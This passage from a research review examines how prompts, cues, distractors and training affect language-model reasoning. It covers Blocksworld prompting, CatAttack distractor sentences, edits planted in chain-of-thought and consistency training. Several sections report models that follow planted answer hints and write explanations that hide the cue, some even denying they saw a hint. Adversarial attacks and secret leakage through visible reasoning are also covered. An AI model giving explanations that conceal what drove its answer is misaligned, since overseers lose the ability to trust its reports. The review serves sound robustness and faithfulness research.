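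The demonstrations used 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems used 3 to 20. Some prompts explained a method. One method, which works for every Blocksworld problem, is to put all the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks. Another works only when the blocks are already on the table. The results table shows accuracy on 261 of the simple stacking problems.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
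|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Demonstrations that justify each move | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Demonstrations of stacking, no explanation | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Method for all Blocksworld problems | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Method for stacking from the table | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

A general request for reasoning had almost no effect, but an explicit method helped a lot. Stechly and colleagues conclude that only very specific prompts work well, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. The general method came close to the narrow one for both GPT-4 models and beat it by more than 12 points for Claude 3 Opus.

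Their other, stronger main finding is that accuracy fell sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew taller than those in the demonstrations. Someone who had learned the method would handle the twelfth block as easily as the third, apart from the occasional slip.

Slips do add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps without error with probability

pⁿ

so 99% accuracy per step gives only about 82% over 20 steps. Stechly and colleagues checked this explanation on long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 different calculations can occur, and all five models they tested got every one right. GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless failed on long expressions, so they conclude that it hadn't learned the procedure. But simplifying an expression also means finding the innermost brackets and copying the rest correctly, and they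 didn't test those steps separately. Weak skill at keeping track of a long expression remains possible.

Another task was to join the last letters of a list of words. On long lists, worked demonstrations led GPT-4 Turbo to use the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. The model seems to have picked up the form of the solution more than the procedure. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports a similar result in the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from given numbers. Models that saw step-by-step examples wrote answers in the same style but often failed to find a solution. The paper argues that such examples show one straight path, whereas planning often requires going back and trying another. This can't fully explain the problem with stacking blocks from the table, because that task needs no search.

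No one appears to have published a repeat of these Blocksworld prompts on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, which showed models only ordinary GSM8K demonstrations and then tested them on problems with two added clauses. o1-preview solved 94.0% of these problems and Gemma 2 9B solved 41.8%, so prompting doesn't explain the difference. Switching a single model's extended reasoning on and off doesn't test prompting alone either. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses the same system prompt in both modes, but the sampling settings differ, and the demonstrations include written reasoning in only one mode.

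### Format and scoring

All these trials compare prompts that differ in content, but a prompt's format can matter as much. For example, one prompt might have "Question:" and "Answer:" before each item and another "QUESTION" and "ANSWER" without colons, a difference a person would hardly notice. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied such details in few-shot prompts for several open models. For LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not remove this sensitivity.

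Sensitivity to format is a different weakness from reliance on shortcuts, because a formatting detail such as a colon isn't a cue to the answer. It still complicates the search for better prompts. A new instruction usually changes the layout as well as the content, and a gain of five points is small next to the differences that format alone can cause. Sclar and colleagues also found that a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another, so comparing models in a single format may favour one of them by accident. Testing each prompt in several formats would show whether it still performs better when the format changes.

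*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the measured prompt sensitivity to how researchers score the answers. Many evaluations use a simple program to extract the answer from the model's response. In the GSM-Symbolic studies, for example, the program can fall back on the last number. If a model wrote "Oliver has 190 kiwis after 3 days", that rule would record the answer as 3. A prompt that led the model to finish with the total would then appear to improve its arithmetic.

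Scoring can't account for all of the sensitivity. The empty answers that Llama 3 8B gave to the reworded prompts were real failures, because they contained no solution for a better scoring rule to find. Whether a badly formatted answer counts as a failure also depends on how it will be used. A person would understand the sentence about the kiwis, but a program that needs a single number would still get the wrong one. Counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones would show how much of a prompt's benefit comes from better reasoning and how much from a more clearly formatted final answer.

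## Misleading text and errors placed in the reasoning

New numbers or an extra clause in a mathematics problem may mislead a model by accident. Other researchers add text to mislead the model deliberately, without changing the right answer. AdvGLUE did this with short classification tasks, where the models gave only a label. Later studies test models that write out their reasoning, which should give them a chance to identify the added text as irrelevant. Some of these studies put the text in the question, and others put an error in the reasoning itself.

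### Suggested answers

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. They added a cue to the prompt, either by suggesting an answer or by reordering the options in the demonstrations so that the right answer was always "(A)". When the cue pointed to a wrong option, accuracy under step-by-step prompting fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

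The models wrote explanations that argued for the wrong option without mentioning the cue, so someone who read only the explanation would think the model had made an ordinary mistake. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) treats this as the foundational demonstration, for modern language models, that a prompt can sway an answer without the explanation showing it.

The "(A)" pattern is a planted cue, like the meaningless sentences that Tang and colleagues added to film reviews. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which trains models to resist such cues, includes a similar one, a black square that marks the correct answer in each demonstration and a wrong answer in the test question.

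Written reasoning may offer little protection because the cue is already in the prompt when the model writes its first step, so the cue can influence every step as well as the final answer.

Reasoning models also tend not to mention the cues they rely on. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases where a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, although its answer depended on one.

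*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a model might narrow a question down to two options by sound reasoning and then choose the one the user suggested. Its explanation would be incomplete, but the part about the rejected options could still be accurate. This argument doesn't apply to a model that denies seeing the hint.

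*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) cites two studies that bear on how much accuracy a model loses to a cue, which is separate from how often it mentions the cue. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) found that an expert's endorsement of a wrong answer made models less accurate and more confident in their errors. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models remained susceptible to authority and majority opinion despite attempts to prevent this.

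### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that mislead a model even though they have nothing to do with the problem, unlike a suggested answer, which at least looks relevant. They named their method CatAttack after one of these sentences, a piece of trivia about cats.

The search for misleading rewrites used DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that answers without long reasoning, because testing every candidate on a reasoning model would have been slow. GPT-4o rewrote each problem up to 20 times until V3 gave a wrong answer. This worked for 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had solved, and 114 of the rewritten problems also produced a wrong answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. When people checked these 114, only about 60% still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong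 in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 real failures.

Rajeev and colleagues then chose three additions that fit any problem: a piece of general advice, the trivia, and a question suggesting a number. They tested each one on 225 problems and counted a problem as failed if any of the three led to an error. R1's error rate rose from its normal 1.5% to 4.5%. For a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's output, the rate rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

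The threefold increase is less impressive than it looks, because the combined score gives the model three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the chance of an error on one attempt, then the chance of at least one error in three independent attempts without any added text is

1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

The same calculation for the Qwen model gives 8.2%. A model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so real attempts aren't independent, and three plain attempts would probably produce somewhat fewer failures than calculated. Even so, the combined score can't show how much of the increase comes from the added text.

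The results for single additions are a fairer test. R1's error rate rose by a factor of 1.7 with the advice and 2.0 with the suggested number, but did not change with the fact about cats. For the Qwen model, the factors were 1.9 for the advice and 1.2 for the other two. Yet according to the paper's abstract, the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of an error. The measured factors are also based on few errors, since 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four.

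The suggested number hurt R1's performance the most, which fits the earlier results on suggested answers. In the paper's example, the correct answer is 160, the added question suggests a number near 175, and the paper gives the model's two answers as 171.43 and 160. The paper probably lists these in the wrong order, since its order would make 160 the error. If 171.43 was the answer to the altered problem, the model's answer moved towards the suggested number without matching it.

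The added text had a clearer effect on response length. R1's response was more than 1.5 times as long as the original in 28% of cases, compared with 26% for OpenAI's o1, 17% for o3-mini and 42% for the Qwen model. Some responses would have been longer by chance. Users pay for the extra text even when the answer is right.

### Whether longer reasoning magnifies the noise

A model that reasons longer has more chances to dismiss an irrelevant sentence, but also more chances to use it. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared these possibilities in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* by varying how much reasoning the same model could write. Like prompting, this leaves the model's weights unchanged, although it is a setting rather than a prompt.

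The test problems were the 30 hard competition problems in AIME 2024 and 1,200 logic questions from LogicAsker. For each problem, DeepSeek V3 wrote a sentence that was on the same topic but irrelevant to solving it. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without that sentence, then with it.

| Model and test | No extended reasoning | Up to 2,048 tokens | Up to 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 20.8 → 18.8 | 24.6 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 25.0 |
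| Qwen3-14B, AIME | 31.7 → 29.6 | 40.0 → 35.4 | 49.2 → 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, AIME | 53.3 → 51.7 | 57.5 → 55.0 | 61.7 → 58.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, LogicAsker | 57.9 → 53.7 | 65.5 → 55.2 | 69.8 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, LogicAsker | 56.6 → 55.2 | 82.8 → 79.6 | 83.7 → 73.3 |
| GLM-4.6, LogicAsker | 98.2 → 98.1 | 99.7 → 99.4 | 100.0 → 99.7 |

In every row, the added sentence lowers accuracy more at 4,096 tokens than without extended reasoning, but accuracy with the sentence is still higher at 4,096 tokens. A user with noisy questions would therefore still want the longer reasoning. The one reversal is Qwen3-14B on LogicAsker, which scored 79.6% on the noisy questions with the shorter limit and 73.3% with the longer one.

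A model that solves more problems has more correct answers to lose. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the original accuracy. If A is accuracy on the original problems and A′ is accuracy with the added text,

relative loss = (A − A′) / A

For Qwen3-8B on AIME, this rose from 10% without extended reasoning to 21% at 4,096 tokens. However, one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the loss grew from less than one problem to two.

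LogicAsker provides more questions, but the printed examples ask for "yes" or "no", so a model could score about 50% by guessing. Dividing by A − 50 instead of A measures the loss as a share of the model's accuracy above guessing. As the limit rises, this share is 53%, 66% and 59% for Qwen3-8B and 20%, 10% and 31% for Qwen3-14B, so it does not increase steadily for either model.

In a second test, Wu and colleagues wrapped each AIME problem in a conversation between a child and a grandparent. Extended reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 17.5 points on the original problems but by only 4.2 on the wrapped ones.

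Wu and colleagues attribute the larger losses to what they call attention dilution. When a model generates a word, it distributes a fixed amount of attention over all the earlier text, so longer reasoning leaves less for the question. They found that attention to the question does fall as the reasoning grows. This could explain why a model loses track of the problem, but the irrelevant sentence is also part of the question and should lose attention too. Another possible cause is the token limit. If the added sentence makes the reasoning longer, as in the CatAttack results, the model may more often reach the limit before it gives an answer.

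As a remedy, they propose repeating the whole input after the reasoning, just before the model answers. This changes only the text the model receives. Their main test of this remedy measured how often Qwen3 models refused harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether repetition would recover the lost accuracy on mathematics or logic.

### Copying, correcting or ignoring an error

Suppose a model correctly works out that 42 + 14 = 56 on the way to an answer. An experimenter changes the 56 to 54, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The model may copy the error into its answer, point it out and correct it, or continue with the right number without mentioning the error.

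Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata published an experiment of this kind, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, in February 2026. Aravindan and Kejriwal ran another in March, and Jia and Mu ran one in September. The table shows how the designs differ.

| | von Recum and colleagues | Aravindan and Kejriwal | Jia and Mu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 9 open reasoning models, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | 13 models, from Ministral 3B to GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model |
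| Reasoning they altered | The model's own | A solution supplied with the problem | The model's own |
| Kinds of change | 7, including false facts, unrelated text and rewording | 5, including wrong sums, changed units and a false opinion | 7, including wrong numbers and false claims about the answer |
| Problems | 1,157 in mathematics, science and logic, all of which every model had solved | 100 from GSM8K for each kind of change | Problems from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard that the model had solved |

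Von Recum and colleagues report the most reassuring results. They made changes at five points in each solution and generated eight continuations after each change. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations were correct. Nearly all the models passed on nearly all the problems, and the smallest model did worst. After up to five wrong steps in a row, the two strongest models passed more than 99% of the time.

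Aravindan and Kejriwal found a much wider range. The table gives accuracy when the model continued a correct partial solution, then an altered one.

| Model | Wrong sum | Changed units | False opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 | 86 → 79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 → 39 | 85 → 74 | 95 → 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 61 | 87 → 80 | 90 → 73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 | 97 → 99 |
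| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 | 98 → 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 | 99 → 100 |
| Average of all 13 | 96.4 → 78.4 | 94.8 → 86.2 | 96.4 → 93.5 |

The wrong sums did the most harm, mainly to small models. GPT-4o mini took 54 as the total in the example above and halved it, while Gemini 3 Flash flagged a similar error as a typo and recalculated.

The other columns are harder to interpret. The unit change is correct arithmetic, such as 9,600 seconds for 160 minutes, and Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many questions don't state which unit the answer should be in. The false opinion was often absurd. According to the sentence added to one problem, the author thought three quarters of 4,000 was −8,528. A model that ignores such an opinion might still accept a plausible wrong answer like those Turpin and colleagues suggested.

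Omitting steps also lowered average accuracy, by about 2 points, and adding irrelevant steps lowered it by less than half a point. But the irrelevant additions left the correct solution in place, which in the printed example included the final answer. The models could have scored well by copying that answer, so the result is weak evidence that they can filter out irrelevant text.

### The effect of difficulty

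Jia and Mu varied the difficulty of the problems and the kind of error. The table shows each model's ordinary accuracy and how often it gave a wrong answer after an error was placed in its reasoning, which they count as copying the error.

| Model | GSM8K, accuracy | GSM8K, copied | MMLU, accuracy | MMLU, copied | BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy | BIG-Bench Hard, copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 | 3.9 | 74.8 | 22.3 | 57.9 | 40.9 |
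| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 | 12.4 | 40.8 | 62.8 | 40.1 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 38.5 | 5.1 | 52.4 | 2.7 | 20.2 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama copied more errors on the tests that were harder for them. The kinds of error also differed between tests, so Jia and Mu ran further trials using the same kinds of error on each test. Gemma copied 3.9% of wrong numbers on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. For errors stated in words, such as a false claim about the answer, the rates were 6.5% on GSM8K and 18.6% on the arithmetic problems.

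The arithmetic task is an extreme case, since Gemma copied under 20% of wrong numbers on two other tasks from the same collection. The clearest evidence of variation comes from within MMLU, where copying ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, even though the question format and kinds of error were the same throughout.

Copying is easier to measure than the difference between correcting an error and ignoring it. A language model classified the responses, and changing its instructions raised the share classified as ignoring the error from 4.0% to 89.2% among responses that recovered. The copying rate stayed the same, but it is less reliable on BIG-Bench Hard, where the scoring program sometimes marked correct answers wrong. In a random sample, human annotators found copying in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard responses, compared with the study's 44%. They found it in 15%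 of MMLU responses and no GSM8K responses, so the pattern remains but is weaker than in the table.

### Why the three studies disagree

Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points from wrong sums in Aravindan and Kejriwal's trial, but copied only 12.4% of wrong numbers on the same dataset in Jia and Mu's. The choice of problems could explain much of this difference. Jia and Mu kept only problems the model had solved by itself, whereas Aravindan and Kejriwal kept all the problems they drew. Llama solved 96% of those when it continued a correct partial solution, but only 55.3% of GSM8K problems unaided in Jia and Mu's trial. Different prompts may account for some of that gap, but the partial solution probably helped Llama with problems it couldn't otherwise solve, and on those it would have had little basis for rejecting a wrong step.

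It may also matter whether the model wrote the reasoning itself. A model asked to complete a partial solution it was given has some reason to accept the existing steps. If the model wrote those steps, they may already contain what it needs to recover from an error.

Von Recum and colleagues tested recovery under the easiest conditions, using only problems that all nine models, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters, had solved. Their measure can also overstate robustness. A model that gets each continuation right with probability 0.8 will get at least five of eight right about 94% of the time, so it would look almost fully robust even though one in five of its answers was wrong.

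Training is the other major difference, since von Recum and colleagues tested only reasoning models. Jia and Mu tested one of the same models, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and both teams found that it usually recovered. In Jia and Mu's trial, it copied far fewer errors than Llama, although its ordinary accuracy was lower on two of the three tests, which suggests that reasoning training reduces copying. However, Jia and Mu altered the solution that the model writes after its long private reasoning. The model may already have worked out the answer by then, which would make a later error easy to ignore.

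Aravindan and Kejriwal also attribute better recovery from wrong sums to model size, but their estimate depends on guesses about the sizes of closed models, and the larger models were also trained differently. Von Recum and colleagues found a similar effect when one model finished another's reasoning. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when it took over from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the smaller model recovered in 67.1% when the roles were reversed. Recovery seems to depend mainly on the ability of the model that finishes the problem.

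### Prompting a model to doubt its reasoning

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "let me check" soon after an inserted error. About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed such doubt. The share rose sharply after a false fact or unrelated text was inserted, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in reasoning that ended with the right answer.

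Von Recum and colleagues ran a small test of defensive text by adding the word "Wait" after each change to the reasoning. On the logic problems, this raised the pass rate by up to 20.5 points when the inserted text was the start of reasoning about another topic, but by about one point or less when it was a wrong step or a false fact. The word seems to help a model return to the problem more than it helps the model find a mistake. The experimenters also knew where to put it, whereas a user would first have to find the error.

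Rewording the reasoning reduced accuracy more consistently than the other changes did, even though it preserved the meaning. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. For most models, the reasoning also became much shorter. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. But the larger loss of accuracy may be partly because rewording changed all of the reasoning up to that point, while the other changes affected a single step.

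Recovery can take much more reasoning. An unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia made the rest of the reasoning between 53% and 665% longer, depending on the model. But extra length isn't always due to recovery, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step from another model.

### When a cue has already settled the answer

Answer and reasoning are most strongly separated when the model has to answer first. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this order and searched for small changes to the questions that disrupted the explanation but left the answer right. In one example, a small DeepSeek model correctly answered that three children had 16 balloons altogether. In its explanation, it counted one child's two balloons twice, got 18 and wrote that this didn't match its answer.

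The experiment shows that a correct answer is poor evidence for the explanation that follows it. Because the answer came first, the wrong explanation couldn't affect it, so the experiment doesn't show that models normally decide before they reason.

In ordinary step-by-step prompting, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, and a cue could produce a wrong answer in two ways. It might affect the answer directly, with the written steps making little difference. Jia and Mu's results on easy problems show that models can reach an answer that conflicts with a written step. The cue might instead distort the steps, which the model then follows, as models often do on hard problems. The explanations that Turpin and colleagues collected fit both accounts, because in either case the text argues for the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion.

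In the first case, asking for more careful reasoning would help only if it also gave the written steps more influence over the answer. In the second, it would help only if the cue no longer distorted the steps. Removing the cue before the model starts reasoning addresses both problems. Weston and Sukhbaatar's rewriting step aims to do this, and it recovered about twice as much accuracy as an instruction to answer without bias. Asking the question again without the suggestion is also a better check than reading the explanation, because it shows whether the model's answer stays the same.

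## What training changes that prompting does not

A user can delete a suggested answer from a prompt or tell the model to ignore it, but whether the instruction works depends partly on the model's earlier training. Experiments that change the training, or vary how long a trained model reasons, help separate the prompt's effect from what the model could already do.

### Longer reasoning and attacks

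The operator of a reasoning model can often set a limit on how long it reasons. Raising that limit allows more computation per answer without changing the weights or the prompt.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether reasoning for longer makes models harder to mislead with text written for that purpose. They tried a variety of these attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, two reasoning models from 2024. In many cases, the share of attacks that succeeded fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The researchers had not trained the models against attacks on these tasks, and they did not adapt the extra reasoning to the kind of attack.

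In some settings, however, more computation did not make the models more reliable. The researchers also explored new attacks aimed specifically at reasoning models.

Smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 can benefit too, as Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found by controlling how long they reasoned. But this holds when an attacker sees only the final answer. When the reasoning itself was visible, more of it consistently made the models less robust. Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose an attacker wants the model to reveal a secret, and each token of reasoning has a small, independent chance p of doing so. Over n tokens, the chance of at least one leak is

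1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 10,000, that is about 10% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for 10,000.

The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on how robust the model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, computation at answer time consistently added more robustness to models that training had already made more robust, and differences in model size didn't explain this. Step-by-step prompting and other simple strategies helped greatly, but only if the model was robust enough initially. These results suggest that asking a model to think harder about an attack can build on its existing robustness but is a poor substitute for it.

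### Longer reasoning and lower accuracy

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy when nobody is attacking the model. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues, who ran the grade-prediction experiment described earlier, searched for such cases. They counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

Existing tests rarely met this standard. Accuracy stayed high on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, and longer reasoning reduced it little even on tasks where larger models do worse. Gema and colleagues therefore built five main tasks to provoke the problem, including some with distractors or spurious features. Their results show that the problem exists, but not how common it is in everyday use.

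A follow-up, *Lost in the Noise* (2026), collected five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared their accuracy. Without distractors, the longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks, including BBQ, and more accurate on two others. With the kind of distractor that had done the most harm in earlier tests, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model tested. The distractors also made the answers longer.

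Because this method compares answers to the same question, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the pattern. But the length of each answer was not controlled, so a distractor might sometimes cause both the error and the extra length. Cutting the reasoning short may therefore not recover the lost accuracy, and it usually didn't when Wu, Xiong and colleagues limited the length.

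### Training a model to answer as if the cue were absent

Consistency training gives a model the same question with and without a cue and adjusts the weights until the two answers match. Weston and Sukhbaatar pursue the same aim with a prompt that rewrites the input to remove a user's opinion before the model answers.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four versions of consistency training. The first trains the model to write the answer it gave without the cue when the cue is present. The second matches the model's internal activations with and without the cue, and the third matches its attention patterns. The fourth uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it.

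Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, two models from 2024, were trained on 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a cue suggesting an answer, such as "I believe the best solution is B", and the suggestion was right in 239 cases. The table shows how often a cue naming a wrong option changed a correct answer to that option. The other cues, which were not used in training, include a planted earlier answer and wrong demonstrations.

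| Training | Gemma, suggested answer | Gemma, other cues | Llama, suggested answer | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| Match the written answer | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| Match activations | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| Match attention | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| Match answer rates | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

All four methods worked on the cue they trained against, and average accuracy without a cue fell by at most five points. The effect on other cues was weaker. Gemma's good result in the last row is partly misleading, because after training it answered "D" on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that usually answers "D" will seldom follow a suggestion to answer "B".

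Suggestions are sometimes right, so Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the models still followed the good ones after training. They took questions that the model got wrong without help and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Averaged over the four methods, Llama followed right suggestions 63% of the time before training and 17% after, and wrong suggestions about 57% before and 14% after. Gemma showed the same pattern. The untrained models followed right suggestions only slightly more often than wrong ones, and training reduced both rates by about the same amount.

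Whether this helps a user depends on how often the user is right. A rough estimate of the change in accuracy is

change = (1 − r) × k × h − r × (1 − k) × g

Here r is the share of suggestions that are right, and k is the share of questions the model answers correctly by itself. Training reduces how often the model follows wrong suggestions by h and right ones by g. For the Llama model with matched answer rates, k is about 0.55, h is 0.38 and g is 0.47, so the change is zero when r is about 0.5. If users are right more than half the time, and equally often on easy and hard questions, this training would make the model's answers worse.

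The position of the suggestion also mattered. In training, it always came before the question. Matching activations or attention removed more than 90% of the harmful following when the suggestion was in the same position at test time, but less than 10% when it came at the end of the prompt. Matching answer rates on Llama held up best, removing 97% with the suggestion before the question and 62% with it at the end. A user could hardly predict this difference from the suggestion's wording.

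Gupta and colleagues used the correct labels to try to teach models to follow suggestions only when they were right. They kept the model's own answer as the target when it was right, replaced it with the suggested answer when that was right, and dropped the remaining questions. Gemma still followed right and wrong suggestions less often by nearly the same amount, 24 and 23 points, and both drops were smaller than with the usual targets. Gupta and colleagues cite more promising work by Qian Wang and others (2026), who used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers when suggestions were right half the time. Those models kept their performance when the suggestion was right.

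Consistency training also seems to leave the mechanism behind the errors in place. Certain attention heads, small components of the network, carry the cue's influence to the answer. Gupta and colleagues corrected between 60% and 91% of the trained models' remaining cue-induced errors by resetting these heads to the values they had without the cue. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

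The study didn't test an untrained model instructed to ignore suggestions, so it can't show whether training works better than prompting on these questions. It does show that changing the weights doesn't by itself teach a model which cues to trust. Deleting every suggestion from the prompt also fails to separate good cues from bad ones, because it removes the correct suggestions too.

### A written rule in the prompt and in training

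The same sentence can serve as an instruction in a prompt or as part of a training method. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these uses on a small arithmetic task. Each of the 200 training examples has two input numbers and an output, such as 13 and 17 with the output 15. In every example, the output equals both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. The two rules give different answers on a test item such as 17 and 5, where the first gives 19 and the second gives 3.

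The written rule states which number to use, without mentioning what to do with it. Gao and colleagues' training method pairs this rule with a false one that names the other number, and minimises

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

L₀ is the model's error on the plain examples, L₊ is its error when the correct rule precedes them, and L₋ is its error when the false rule precedes them. The weights λ and γ set how much the two rule terms count. Because L₋ is subtracted, training makes the right output less likely when the prompt contains the false rule.

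The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B after three kinds of fine-tuning, first without the rule in the test prompt and then with it. The first number is written in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the last two columns describe the same choice in a different way.

| Fine-tuning | Use the first number | Use the second number | Use the Chinese number | Use the English number |
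|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 65.3 → 69.5 | 34.7 → 36.8 | 65.3 → 52.1 | 34.7 → 34.7 |
| Correct rule before each example | 54.2 → 76.0 | 51.6 → 81.1 | 56.3 → 57.2 | 36.8 → 76.3 |
| Correct and false rules contrasted | 96.3 → 99.5 | 100.0 → 99.5 | 96.8 → 86.3 | 97.4 → 94.7 |

After fine-tuning on the examples alone, the model used the first number about two thirds of the time. Adding an instruction to the prompt to use the second number hardly changed that. The instruction had much more effect when the model had also seen it in training, and the contrasting method made it largely unnecessary at test time.

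However, all three models had been fine-tuned. Gao and colleagues did not test prompting alone, which would have meant giving the original Llama model the rule and a few examples in a prompt. Their results show that an instruction may fail once fine-tuning has reinforced the wrong rule, but not that the same instruction would fail on a model without that fine-tuning. Schoch and Ji did use prompting to counteract a shortcut learned in fine-tuning, but with demonstrations instead of an instruction.

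Written rules helped less on more realistic tasks. In one, the model had to choose a diagnosis after reading a misleading suggestion. Accuracy was 37.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 43.7% after training with a rule against trusting suggestions, and 45.2% with the contrasting method. The model trained with the contrasting method scored 68.2% without the misleading suggestion, so the suggestion still lowered its accuracy by 23 points.

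Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 MNLI pairs and tested them on HANS. With the contrasting method, a rule against relying on word overlap raised Llama's accuracy on non-entailment pairs from 39.2% to 47.5%. Accuracy on entailment pairs fell by only about a point, so the gain didn't come merely from choosing the non-entailment label more often. But Llama still gave the shortcut's wrong answer on more than half of the non-entailment pairs, even though it had been trained with a rule that explicitly named the shortcut.

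### Shortcuts learned in reinforcement learning

Training can also create a shortcut that the original model didn't have. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with web search and a Python interpreter, rewarding correct final answers. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual questions, which are easier to answer with a search, and half were mathematics problems.

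In one training run, every factual question began with the tag "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]", and no mathematics problem did. The researchers then added the tag to GSM8K problems, which need no search. The trained model's search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 points. Before training, the difference was 0.1 points. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so someone who checked only the answers would probably have missed the change in search behavior.

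The shortcut formed only under certain conditions:

- **The model had learned to use the tool.** Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% in training, while its accuracy on mathematics barely changed. Tags on the mathematics problems that suggested programming did not produce a comparable habit of using Python.
- **The tag suggested the tool.** Programming tags on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.
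- **The tag was a reliable cue.** With another cue, an instruction about the format of the answer, the effect on harder mathematics problems was 21.7 points when the cue always went with factual questions and 11.7 when it did so 80% of the time. At 70% it was zero.

Each condition had only one training run, so the exact threshold could be partly chance.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 Nano to judge each tool call during training and subtracted half a point from the reward for every unnecessary one. The effect of all three search-related cues fell to nearly zero. But they report results for this penalty only on mathematics problems, where searching is almost never necessary, so a model that had stopped searching altogether would look just as good. They did not test whether an instruction to search only when necessary would also work.

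In this case, the user could prevent nearly all of the unnecessary searches by deleting the tag from the prompt, but they would first have to notice that the tag was causing the searches. The learned association would still remain in the weights.

### Reasoning trained to run without words

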